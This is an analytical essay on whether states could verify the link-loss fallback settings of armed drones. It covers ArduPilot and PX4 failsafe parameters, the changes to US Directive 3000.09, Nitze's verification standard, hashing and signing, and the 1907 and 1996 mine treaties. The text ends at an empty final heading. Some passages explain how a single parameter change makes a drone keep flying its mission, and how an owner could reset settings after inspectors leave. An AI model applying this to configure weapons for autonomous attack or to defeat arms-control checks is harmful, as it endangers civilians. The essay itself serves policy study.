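# Could States Verify the Fallback Settings of Autonomous Military Systems?

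## What a fallback setting is and what checking one would mean

Uncrewed military systems are aircraft, boats, ground vehicles and munitions with nobody on board. Most depend on a remote human operator, who steers or supervises them over a radio, cable or satellite connection. Losing that connection is called link loss. It can happen because an enemy jams it, the vehicle moves out of range or behind a hill, or a part breaks. The operator cannot give orders after link loss, so the system needs instructions stored in advance. A fallback setting is the stored instruction that determines what a system does when a normal condition, such as contact with its operator, fails.

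Fallback settings matter to arms control because they can determine whether a weapon is remotely controlled or autonomous. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, put the number of countries with armed uncrewed aircraft at around 40 and described those aircraft as remotely controlled, with people watching the video and deciding what to attack. Autonomous weapons would select and engage targets without a human, and governments have discussed limits on them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A remotely controlled weapon that loses its link and then starts looking for targets has become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. A state might promise that its weapons will never do this, but it is harder to establish whether a rival state could check.

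### From hovering to hunting

Most responses to link loss are mundane. PX4 is an open-source autopilot, the software that keeps a drone in the air and on course. Its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks the possible actions by severity: no action, a warning, holding position, returning, landing, stopping the motors, and finally "flight termination", which turns off all the controllers and can release a parachute. The submersible edition of *GCS Failsafe*, from the rival open-source project ArduPilot, includes holding depth and surfacing.

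PX4 ranks fallback actions by how severe they are for the aircraft. For people beneath an armed aircraft, the order is nearly reversed, because "no action" means the aircraft continues whatever it was doing.

An armed system can carry on in two ways. It may finish an attack that the operator had already ordered, in which case a human chose the target and has lost only the chance to call off the attack. Or it may search an area and attack something that no human chose. Altmann wrote in April 2024 that weapons able to search and attack like this did not yet exist, though early models might have been used in Libya in 2020 and Ukraine in 2023. He excluded close-in defences such as the American Phalanx gun, which have an automatic mode.

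There are also innocent reasons to set an aircraft to carry on after it loses its link. One PX4 user described in a forum post, *Telemetry Loss While Flying in Autonomous Mode*, how a heavy home-built aircraft lost its link during a mission and went into a holding pattern as instructed. The throttle dropped to zero, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. The owner proposed switching off the link-loss response so that the aircraft would fly on next time. An inspector who found the same change on a military drone could not tell from the change alone whether its owner wanted to prevent a stall or was planning an attack.

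### One number in an open-source autopilot

Armed forces publish little about how their autopilots handle link loss, but ArduPilot's public manuals show how small a setting an inspector would be looking for.

ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* for multi-rotor aircraft describes what happens when the aircraft loses contact with the ground control station (GCS), the equipment the operator uses to communicate with it. The station regularly sends a short "heartbeat" message. If none arrives for the number of seconds set in the parameter FS_GCS_TIMEOUT (five by default), the autopilot responds according to the value of another parameter, FS_GCS_ENABLE.

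| FS_GCS_ENABLE | Response after the timeout |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the failsafe is off |
| 1 | Return to the launch point, or land if there is no usable GPS position |
| 2 | Before version 4.0: continue an automatic mission, otherwise as 1 |
| 3 | Return by the "SmartRTL" mode; failing that, an ordinary return; failing that, land |
| 4 | Return by SmartRTL, or land |
| 5 | Land |
| 6 | Fly the landing sequence in the mission file, or return if the file has none |
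| 7 | Brake, or land if the software lacks a brake mode |

Suppose somebody changes the number from 1 to 0. An aircraft that would have turned for home after five seconds without contact now continues its mission. The airframe, motors, radio and weight stay the same, so no photograph or external measurement would show the difference. The change can be made by editing one entry in a parameter list in Mission Planner, a ground-station program.

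FS_GCS_ENABLE alone does not determine what the aircraft does when it loses contact with the ground station. A second parameter, FS_OPTIONS, is a bitmask, a single number whose binary digits act as separate switches. Turning on the digit that ArduPilot labels bit 1, which adds 2 to the stored number, makes the aircraft continue an automatic mission after losing contact. An inspector who had agreed to read only FS_GCS_ENABLE could therefore see an acceptable value of 1 and pass an aircraft that ignores link loss during such a mission.

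When an aircraft continues its mission after losing its link, its response also depends on the mission file, the list of waypoints and commands that the operator loads for a particular flight. Value 6 also passes control to this file. Two aircraft with identical parameters can therefore behave differently after link loss if their operators planned different flights.

The third place is the program, which determines what the numbers do. Since version 4.0, ArduPilot converts a stored 2 into a 1 and turns on the "continue" digit in FS_OPTIONS. An invalid entry such as 99 works like a 1. If no ground station ever connected, the failsafe stays inactive whatever the parameters contain, which a treaty drafter could easily miss.

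PX4 divides the job similarly. Its parameter NAV_DLL_ACT sets the action, COM_DL_LOSS_T sets the timeout, and COM_DLL_EXCEPT lists the flight modes in which the autopilot ignores the loss. The effect of these settings also depends on the program. An older edition of PX4's manual, *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, describes a failsafe that triggers when the link fails during a mission, but the current edition does not limit it to missions.

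Manufacturers that use these parameters choose how to configure them. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives a default of returning after 60 seconds. Skydio's *Supported MAVLink Parameters* also gives return as the default, coded as 2, but lists the parameter as read-only, so a customer can see the number but cannot change it by that route. Skydio presumably can still change it, and a state that commissions its own weapons is closer to Skydio's position than to the customer's.

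Fallback behaviour is harder to check in a trained model. ArduPilot's response to link loss is a rule that a programmer wrote and another programmer can find. A neural network that flies the vehicle or picks its targets contains no such rule. Its behaviour results from training and is spread across many numerical weights, none of which stands for "what to do when the link fails". Mittelsteadt (2021) warned in *AI Verification* that machine learning can produce software that even talented engineers cannot decipher. There may also be no fallback to find, since link loss does not change the behaviour of a model that never needed the operator.

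### Capability, setting and use

A promise about link loss can concern a system's capability (what it is able to do), its setting (what its owner has configured it to do) or its use (what it did). Each kind of promise needs its own evidence.

Capability is the easiest to check when it depends on hardware. Altmann argues that if states banned all armed uncrewed vehicles, inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings. He thinks it is too late for that ban because too many countries already own armed drones. Once remotely controlled weapons are legal, the same machine can operate under remote control or autonomously, and only the control software differs. Checking what the software can do then reveals little about how it is set. Every current copy of ArduPilot's multi-rotor software, for example, contains the code for flying on after link loss, so a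 ban on that capability would cover every aircraft that runs the software, including those set to return home.

To check a setting, an inspector has to read it from the device itself and have some reason to trust that the readout is genuine. Even then, Mittelsteadt points out, the owner could alter the software immediately after the inspection. Altmann goes further, concluding that advance confirmation is "virtually impossible" because a version with autonomous attack could follow within a short time. The only way to see a setting from outside is to cut the vehicle's communication link and watch what it does. The host of an inspection could stage such a test, and an enemy could run one with a jammer, but either test would show only how one vehicle was set on that day.

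Evidence of use consists of recordings, wreckage and witness accounts. It becomes available only after an attack, so it cannot prevent the first breach. It has an advantage over a readout of the setting, because a weapon's past behaviour cannot be changed, although the record of it can be falsified. A fallback setting has no effect until a link fails, so it may go unused for years, during which there is no such evidence to collect.

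### Verification and Nitze's standard

Verification means gathering evidence about whether another party is keeping an agreement, and judging that evidence. Specialists often separate the two. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, notes that "monitoring" generally refers to collecting the information and "verification" to the judgement, which political leaders make. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, lists five components of verification: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Resolution is what a country does when it concludes that the other side has broken the rules. Woolf writes that no treaty is completely verifiable.

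The usual standard for how good the evidence must be comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms-control negotiator and adviser to the Reagan administration. As Mittelsteadt quotes it, if the other side broke a treaty in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit. Testifying in 1988 for the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, Nitze claimed high confidence but expressly not perfect confidence. Reagan administration officials wanted a standard that was stricter on paper and would also catch militarily unimportant violations, because ignoring them would be politically damaging. Woolf finds that the two standards were much the same in practice.

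Nitze's standard compares times. Let *d* be the time needed to detect a violation, *r* the time needed to respond, and *b* the time the violator needs to benefit from the violation. The standard holds when *d* + *r* is less than *b*. For missiles, *b* is long because the violator has to build and deploy them. For a fallback setting, *b* can be as short as the time it takes to load a new number into a fleet and launch it. Altering thousands of drones may have great military significance even though altering one has none, and going from one to thousands requires no manufacturing. An agreement on settings therefore needs either very fast detection or some obstacle that slows the change.

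Inspecting a sample would not solve this. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the U.S. Senate's 2010 assessment of the New START nuclear treaty, reasons that repeated clean inspections of missiles chosen by the inspectors make large-scale cheating less likely. If three in ten weapons in a large arsenal broke the rules, ten random checks would miss all of them only about 3 per cent of the time. But this calculation assumes that nobody alters a chosen weapon before the inspectors reach it. Removing a surplus warhead from a missile takes a crew with equipment, whereas an owner could correct a parameter while the inspectors were arriving.

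The same report criticises Nitze's definition for omitting deterrence, because the most effective verification persuades a government not to cheat at all. Even imperfect checks can deter, since a state that cannot be sure of escaping discovery may decide that the gain is not worth the risk, even where inspectors could not have reacted in time. How much this helps depends on how much a violator could gain from a single surprise attack.

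### Hashes and signatures

Most technical proposals for checking software start from the hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. In Mittelsteadt's example, the common hash function SHA-256 turns the Book of Genesis, 39,808 words in the King James Version, into 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and a change to a single letter gives a completely different one. In practice nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. An inspector could therefore approve a program, keep its hash rather than a copy of the code, and compare hashes on a later visit.

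Autopilots commonly store parameters separately from the program, so a hash of the program alone would stay the same if somebody changed a fallback setting from 1 to 0. Hashing the parameter by itself could reveal a value the owner meant to keep private. If the parameter has only eight permitted values, an inspector could hash all eight and see which one matched. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing. A hash also doesn't establish whether the original software was acceptable, so somebody still has to examine it once.

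A digital signature also shows who approved the data. The signer's computer calculates the signature from the file's hash and a secret number, the private key, and the signer publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Two states could both sign the version they had agreed on, and a device could load only files that carry both signatures. But the owner builds the device and could leave out that check. A signed file on an inspector's laptop also does not show what a drone in a hangar is running. Remote attestation is an attempt to show this, using a protected chip in the device that signs a report of what the device has loaded.

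### Five questions for any promise

A rival government needs to find out five things to decide how far to rely on the promise, whether it concerns a mine, a missile or a drone.

1. What exactly did the state promise?
2. What evidence could the other side see?
3. How long would it take to reverse the promised condition after a check?
4. Which secrets would a check expose?
5. What happened, or what would probably happen?

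A vague answer to the first question can make the rest impossible to answer. The United States and Russia agreed in the 2002 Moscow Treaty to limit deployed strategic warheads, but, as Woolf explains, they never agreed on definitions for counting them. Each declared a number that the other could not confirm. A declaration that "our drones return when they lose contact" has the same weakness until someone specifies the timeout, the exceptions, and what counts as contact.

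The third question is how long a party needs to undo a compliant setting after an inspector has checked it, which is called the reversal time. With ArduPilot, this takes seconds for one aircraft. For a fleet, it depends on how many crews and ground stations are available.

Secrecy is a serious obstacle to checking a fallback setting, because the setting itself is useful to an enemy. An enemy who learned that a drone turns for home after five seconds without a heartbeat signal would know how long to jam it, and could follow it back to its launch site. Armed forces have resisted inspection for weaker reasons. According to the Senate report, the American Joint Staff preferred to cover sea-launched cruise missiles in a separate political arrangement rather than in the 1991 START treaty, to avoid any verification of them.

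The last question covers the response to a breach as well as the breach itself. The Soviet Union violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and later admitted the violation and remedied it. When it violated the Biological Weapons Convention, however, the United States could do little beyond publicising the evidence and preparing for possible attack, as the Senate report concedes.

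## The United States' rule on lost communications

In November 2012, the US Department of Defense set a written limit on what its armed drones could do after losing their communications link. The limit was one sentence in Directive 3000.09, an internal order on autonomy in American weapons. The department left that sentence out when it reissued the directive in January 2023. The current rules still restrict a drone that starts searching for targets when its link fails, but readers have to piece the restriction together from several passages that are mostly about other things.

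### The clause of 2012

The directive sorts weapons by who chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may steer itself to a target, but it attacks only what a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can choose its own targets. The clause on lost communications in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Designers had to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" such a weapon would not select and engage targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

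That wording forbade one act and left every other fallback open, including finishing an attack on a target the operator had already chosen. The clause did not specify how long a silence had to last before the rule applied, though the word "degraded" extended it to weak and intermittent links as well as dead ones. The operator could also choose a "specific target group" instead of a single target, but the 2012 edition did not define that term.

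The clause was weaker than it looks on its own, because the directive did not ban weapons that failed to meet it. Developers of such weapons needed the approval of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. A drone could go through ordinary procurement without these approvals if it stopped hunting for targets when it lost contact. The rules are broadly the same today. An article in War on the Rocks calls it a myth that the directive prohibits fully autonomous weapons, since it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

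### What the 2023 edition changed

The 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* dropped the directive's clause on lost communications. The official account of the reissue, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, described the core of the directive as unchanged, which is fair for the overall scheme but not for link loss. The new edition exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no "modes of operation in which they are intended to function" as autonomous weapons. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, takes this to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. He led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and his notes on the new edition cover dozens of changes but not the removal of the communications clause.

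A drone that begins to hunt for targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it should go to senior review under either edition. But the 2012 clause was about design and its 2023 replacement is about intention, which is harder to verify. A test engineer can cut a drone's link and watch whether it hunts, but no test can show what its owner intends. Suppose a manufacturer ships a drone whose software is able to hunt, switches the function off and describes the product as semi-autonomous. The question under the 2012 wording was whether the design kept the drone from hunting, whereas under the 2023 wording officials could argue about whether a disabled function is an intended mode.

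The 2023 edition does restrict what a weapon may do after losing its link, in two less obvious places. Weapons must complete an attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended. If they can't, they must break it off or get further operator input. Scharre notes that the area limit is new. A drone without a link cannot get operator input, so it must break off the attack once it runs out of time or leaves the area. The passage does not require it to stop before then.

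The other place concerns weapons that choose targets themselves under human supervision. The directive exempts these from senior review when they defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment rather than people. If a gun defending an uncrewed ship loses its link to a supervisor ashore, the supervisor can no longer stop it. Yet the glossary defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene even when it fails, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, the gun must stop firing when it loses its link, or have a second link. The directive does not state this explicitly, and its definition of failure also allows the opposite reading, since minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives.

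In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from a Washington think tank, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a yearly review after that. In mid-August, *DoW Directives*, the official index of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), still listed the January 2023 text. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so a newer edition may exist.

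### A truck, a type of tank and a submarine

The easiest case is a drone that has already locked on to its target. An operator selects a truck on the video feed and fixes the drone's tracker on it, then a jammer cuts the link 800 metres before impact. The drone may still hit the truck under the 2023 edition, which classes guidance towards a selected target as a semi-autonomous function. The 2012 clause also allowed the attack. If a bus pulls up beside the truck in the last few seconds, neither edition requires the drone to turn away merely because the operator can no longer stop it.

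Smoke makes the case harder. If it hides the truck for two seconds and the tracker picks up a different vehicle, the drone will mistakenly hit something that no human chose. The directive allows some of this risk. It treats homing munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Compliance therefore depends on probability, so one wrong hit would not prove that the design broke the rule, even if investigators could reconstruct the hit from the wreckage.

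Under the 2023 glossary, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a general class or a particular model does not. This affects loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target to dive on. If the crew has loaded only a model of tank and the link then fails, the operator has not selected the tanks that the munition attacks. Before 2023, somebody could have argued that the operator had, because "tanks of this model" was a specific target group. Scharre considers the definition the most significant clarification in the new edition, because the undefined term had caused considerable confusion. A munition that attacks any tank of the right model is an autonomous weapon and needs senior review, whether or not it ever had a link.

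The definition does not settle some cases. An operator might select "the six tanks on this road" and lose contact, and there might be nine tanks by the time the munition arrives. Or the operator might draw a box on a map and select every tank inside it, including any that drive in later. The first looks like a particular formation and the second much more like a class of target limited to an area, but the glossary gives no rule for telling them apart. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published doubts in July 2026 that the categories are precise enough for different kinds of target groups, and negotiators at the CCW have had to find their own wording for specific targets.

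The 2012 clause had a different gap for underwater vehicles. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a submerged vehicle is normally out of contact and may surface only occasionally to receive orders. The clause applied "in the event of" lost communications, and a designer could have argued that a vehicle meant to spend days out of contact had not lost anything. The broader definitions work better here because they depend on whether an operator selected the target, not on whether the vehicle is in contact. Under them, a vehicle sent to sink a particular ship at a particular berth is semi-autonomous, while one sent to patrol a strait and attack enemy submarines is autonomous from the moment it dives.

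Those definitions still leave some cases unclear. The directive does not apply to mines, but an armed vehicle that lies on the seabed waiting for a ship to pass does much the same job as a mine, so its owner would have some reason to call it one.

### Why armed forces want drones that carry on

The main military objection to any limit is that enemies often cause link loss deliberately. If a drone abandons its mission whenever it loses its link, a jammer protects its target as well as a missile would, and far more cheaply.

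Simple physics makes the end of the flight the worst part. A drone receives its operator's commands from one direction and the jammer's noise from another, and both signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel. In open space, with similar antennas, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is

*J/S* = (*P*<sub>J</sub> / *P*<sub>S</sub>) × (*d*<sub>S</sub> / *d*<sub>J</sub>)²

where *P*<sub>J</sub> and *P*<sub>S</sub> are the powers of the jammer and the operator's transmitter, and *d*<sub>J</sub> and *d*<sub>S</sub> are their distances from the drone. Put the operator 10 kilometres from a target with a jammer of equal power beside it. Halfway there the two signals are equally strong. One kilometre out, the jamming is 81 times stronger, and at 200 metres it is about 2,400 times stronger. Radios that hop between frequencies can cope with some of this. But a drone diving on a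 target also drops behind trees and hills, which block the operator's signal further.

The war in Ukraine has made lost communications an everyday problem. Both armies jam small attack drones, and by 2025 both were using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries commands and video without a radio signal that can be jammed. The cable adds weight and can snag or break. Developers have also fitted drones with terminal guidance. The operator marks a target on the video, and a small onboard computer tracks it and steers the drone into it if the link fails. A hit rate for terminal guidance would mean little unless we also knew how heavy the jamming was, what counted as a hit, and how well the same crews did when steering manually.

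A drone can use terminal guidance of this kind without being allowed to search for its own targets. A limit on such searching therefore reduces military effectiveness less than it first appears, although the reduction depends heavily on when the link fails. In an invented example, 30 of 100 drones keep their link throughout. In the first case, 50 lose it after the operator has selected a target and 20 lose it before. In the second, the enemy jams further out, so only 10 lose it after selection and 60 lose it before. The table gives the number of drones still able to attack, not the number of hits.

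| Rule after link loss | Late jamming | Early jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Break off every attack | 30 | 30 |
| Finish attacks on selected targets only | 80 | 40 |
| Search and attack freely | 100 | 100 |

With late jamming, a rule like the 2012 clause results in 20 fewer attacks, compared with 70 fewer under a rule to break off. With early jamming, the 2012-style rule results in 60 fewer. An enemy who knew about the limit would have a reason to build longer-ranged jammers. The bottom row also overstates the benefit of free search, because some of the additional attacks would hit the wrong targets.

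Distance has the same effect as early jamming. The article in War on the Rocks calls autonomous weapons increasingly critical because American forces are preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A limit would do little to hinder an attack on an airfield there, since an operator can select a runway before launch and it will not move. But a ship travelling at 20 knots could be anywhere within 74 kilometres of its position in a two-hour-old satellite image, an area of about 17,000 square kilometres. A missile searching that area for the ship an operator selected from the image may find another one first. Its designers would have to give it a very reliable way to tell the two apart or accept that it was selecting its own target.

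US interest in such weapons is growing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that planners had received deadlines for a command that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

### Who checks inside the Pentagon

Both editions rely mostly on testing to check weapons. They require realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and further tests whenever somebody changes a weapon after its initial operational trials. The 2012 edition was unusually specific about software, requiring testers to look for new operating states, such as "searching" or "returning", and for changes in the state transition matrix, which records the states a weapon can move between. A fallback setting is an entry in such a matrix. If a drone that used to go from "searching" to "returning" when it lost its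 link now goes to "attacking", a competent test should find the change.

The 2023 edition keeps the search for new states but replaces the specific check on the matrix with a search for "other relevant changes", and it lets the department's test director decide on some of the follow-up testing. Scharre sees the looser wording as useful flexibility in a fast-moving field, but it leaves a gap for changes to parameters. Changing ArduPilot's link-loss number from 1 to 0 adds no state and no code, so a test team that looked only for new software might not repeat the link-loss trial.

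In addition to testing, the current version of the rule requires senior officials to review a weapon twice, before development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon can keep to its limits of time and area and that lawyers have reviewed it. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved.

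Much depends on the earlier decision about whether a weapon needs review at all. Procurement officials who find that it does not must now document that finding, which Scharre likens to adding a box to tick, and a working group can advise them. Combatant commanders, who run operations in each region, must also ensure that nobody in the field modifies a weapon to work outside the exempt categories without approval. This duty is the one that would catch a crew changing a fallback setting the night before an attack, but the commander responsible for it may want the change.

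The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 edition, the three reviewing officials had to apply for a waiver together, and it could not cover the legal review. Scharre points out that the new edition replaced an "and" with an "or", so any one of them can now apply. The new waiver paragraph also omits the exception for legal review, although a separate passage still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. A war in which jamming was defeating American drones would be an obvious case of urgent need, so the waiver is most likely to be available when the limit matters most.

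### What a foreign government sees

The Pentagon publishes the directive, so foreign governments can read it, but they learn very little about how it works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review or would. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether reviewers have ever refused a weapon, or whether a particular drone skipped review because someone classed it as semi-autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. It also noted that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

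Some of this secrecy would be hard to give up. A useful review file would describe how a weapon behaves under jamming, which countermeasures its designers expected and how its software recognises targets, all of which an enemy could use. Publishing only a list of reviewed weapons would reveal much less and would at least show that reviews were taking place, but a rival would still have to take the contents of each review on trust.

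The written limit is also easy to reverse. A new edition of the directive dropped the 2012 clause with the approval of one American official, and no other country had a say. That change was visible because the new edition was public, but a waiver could stay secret because the directive does not require anyone to announce it. Congress could make the rules harder to undo. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a committee draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the bill would do the same for some of the directive's testing rules. Neither measure would restore the clause on lost communications, and NOTUS noted that the bill does not define human judgment in detail.

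The directive may be making fallback settings quicker to reverse in the weapon itself. It now requires reviewers to have evidence, before an autonomous weapon is fielded, that its operators can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety rule, since a weapon that attacks the wrong things needs to be fixed quickly. But the same capability would let its owner replace a compliant fallback setting soon after a foreign inspector left.

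## Mines that must disarm themselves: the rules of 1907 and 1996

The Pentagon's directive binds only the United States, but treaties have set limits of the same kind on simpler weapons for more than a century. A drifting sea mine or a landmine scattered from an aircraft has no operator after release, like an autonomous system that has permanently lost its communications link. In 1907 and again in 1996, governments agreed on when such weapons must stop being dangerous.

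### One hour for a drifting mine

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship bumps into them. It forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them" (text published by the U.S. State Department). An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

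All three rules describe fallback settings that a designer can build from simple parts. A plug that dissolves in seawater will flood a floating mine and sink it. The pull of a mooring cable can hold a switch closed, so the mine disarms when the cable snaps. The torpedo rule comes closest to the problem of armed drones. It lets a torpedo finish the attack that somebody ordered but forbids it to run on and sink a different ship. The Pentagon set roughly the same limit in 2012.

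The convention did not define control. A mine dropped overboard at night is arguably out of control when it hits the water, but a captain who stayed nearby to warn off other ships could have claimed that the hour had not begun. Countries without suitable mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention did not provide for inspection. Its rules applied only if every country in the war had joined, so if one had not, none of the others were bound by them.

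That last condition severely limited when the convention applied. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact*, it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although it has influenced customary law, which binds states through their general practice. Nor does it strictly cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, noise or pressure rather than to contact. The drafters specified contact mines, and designers later turned to other mechanisms. A rule about drones that lose their "radio link" would have the same flaw, because it would not cover drones that trail a fibre-optic cable.

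### Ten mines in 10,000

The CCW has had a protocol on landmines since 1980, but the original version did not apply to civil wars, where mines did much of their harm. The parties rewrote it at a review conference in 1995 and 1996. The result, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), is strictest about "remotely delivered" anti-personnel mines, which aircraft, guns or rockets scatter over an area.

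Each of these mines must have two ways to stop working. The main one is self-destruction, in which the mine blows itself up. The backup is self-deactivation, in which the mine goes dead because an essential part, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out. At least 90 per cent of activated mines must self-destruct within 30 days of being laid. With both mechanisms, no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

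Suppose an aircraft scatters 10,000 mines and all of them arm. At least 9,000 must have blown up by day 30. Up to 1,000 may remain, and the protocol sets no further limit until day 120, when at most 10 may still work. If the full 1,000 survive the first month, the backup has to disable 990 of them. A manufacturer with a better self-destruct mechanism can make do with a worse backup. Let *s* be the share of mines that fail to self-destruct and *b* the share of those in which the backup fails too. The requirement is then

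*s* ≤ 0.1 and *s* × *b* ≤ 0.001

If only 200 mines survive (*s* = 0.02), the backup is allowed to fail in 10 of them, or 5 per cent. But *b* refers to mines in which something has already gone wrong. If damp or a bad batch of components can impair both mechanisms, a backup that works well in mines without faults may fail much more often in the mines that need it.

The 990 deactivated mines also remain in the ground with their explosive inside, and a deminer cannot distinguish them by sight from the 10 that still work. The limits apply to how the mines are "designed and constructed", so an eleventh live mine on day 121 would raise suspicion of a breach but not prove one.

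The protocol also bans self-deactivating mines with an anti-handling device that can keep working after the mine has deactivated. Such a device explodes when somebody tampers with the mine. A drone inspector who read only one of ArduPilot's two link-loss parameters would face a similar problem.

Mines laid by hand must meet the same figures unless soldiers monitor them inside a marked and fenced area, so the protocol accepts human supervision as a substitute for automatic shutdown. If an enemy attack drives the soldiers out and makes these protections impossible to maintain, the side that laid the mines is excused from maintaining them. The mines stay live, and the side that took the ground must protect civilians from them as far as feasible. An equivalent rule for drones would exempt link loss caused by jamming, which would exclude most of the cases that matter.

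The rules for scattered anti-vehicle mines are much vaguer. These mines need a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". The backup should stop the mine when it no longer serves its military purpose, but no inspector could work out when that would be. On the day of adoption, China's delegate declared that the wording did not prohibit mines of this kind that lacked an effective mechanism, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996).

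### Why there are no inspectors

The protocol relies mainly on annual reports for compliance, which each party submits and the other parties receive before a yearly conference. The reports may cover steps taken to meet the technical requirements, but the protocol asks for reports on "any of the following matters", so a government could write about mine clearance and leave out its self-destruct mechanisms. Parties must consult each other about problems and provide for criminal penalties against people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the rules. Nobody has a right to inspect another country's mines or visit the factories that make them.

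The parties could also put off the standards for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force. It entered into force in December 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Wants Strengthened CCW Landmines Protocol*, so the last deferrals ran to December 2007. Belarus invoked the deferral clause as late as March 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. During a deferral, a scattered anti-personnel mine needed to meet only one of the two requirements.

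Negotiators had considered a far stronger system in a draft from August 1994, annexed to the United Nations' *Rapport intérimaire du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux* (1994). Under that draft, any party could ask a Verification Commission to investigate a suspected breach. The commission would have had 48 hours to decide. It could then have sent experts on as little as 24 hours' notice, with the right to interview people and enter places where they might find evidence. No expert could come from a country fighting in the conflict or from the country that requested the inquiry. The host could shield sensitive equipment unrelated to the allegation. In one version, an inquiry would go ahead unless two-thirds of the commission's voting members found the evidence too weak.

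All of this was in square brackets, which in diplomatic drafts mark text that has not been agreed. Rival proposals relied on annual reporting, and Russia wanted a commission to review the reports. The experts could not even agree on whether to have a verification system.

The United States continued to seek a way to verify compliance. *International Law and Anti-Personnel Land Mines*, by Matheson, sets out the American position after the conference's first session, in Vienna in 1995, where he was the US representative. The United States wanted fact-finding inspections after credible reports of violations, and possible referral of breaches to the UN Security Council. The session ended without agreement on a compliance procedure. Russia, China and Pakistan also refused to accept the self-destruct and self-deactivation requirements, because they had mines that would not comply or might want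 to acquire some. By May 1996 all three had accepted the technical standards, softened by the deferral, but the inspections had been dropped.

Matheson, in *Filling the Gaps in the Conventional Weapons Convention*, later blamed the lack of inspections on the non-aligned governments, a large group of mostly developing countries. They saw inspections as an intrusion on their sovereignty, particularly because the same conference was extending the protocol to civil wars, and foreign inspectors might have arrived while a government was fighting rebels. Extending the rules to civil wars, where mines did the most harm, therefore made it harder to check whether anyone was obeying them.

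The refusal is striking because the American proposal had become so mild. It would have bound only the states that chose to accept it, and a host could have limited access to protect military operations. Perhaps the objectors expected that staying outside an optional system would look like an admission. The conference worked by consensus, so they did not need a majority to block it. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 11th Meeting* (1996) shows Russia's delegate warning in April 1996 that a "maximalist approach" would destroy the work already done, and Argentina and South Korea asking for verification. At the closing session, Belgium complained that states would be able to avoid their new obligations whenever they wished.

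According to Matheson, governments worried more about scrutiny of their territory and operations than about revealing the design of their mines, which an enemy can pick up off the ground anyway. Inspecting drone software would risk exposing both operations and design.

Later attempts were no more successful. American proposals on compliance drew little reaction at the first annual conference, according to the Arms Control Association. A 2005 United Nations paper suggested a compliance committee that would cover only states that explicitly accepted it. Twenty years later, the United Nations was preparing for another annual conference that would review the parties' own reports.

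The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether, did get a somewhat similar inspection procedure, as Matheson notes. A ban is easier to inspect because an undeclared stockpile is itself evidence of a breach. The 1996 protocol lets a state own the mines, so inspectors would have to determine what the mines will do months after they are laid. Norway's delegate had similarly argued in April 1996 that a total ban would be easier to enforce than tighter restrictions.

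### Do the mechanisms work?

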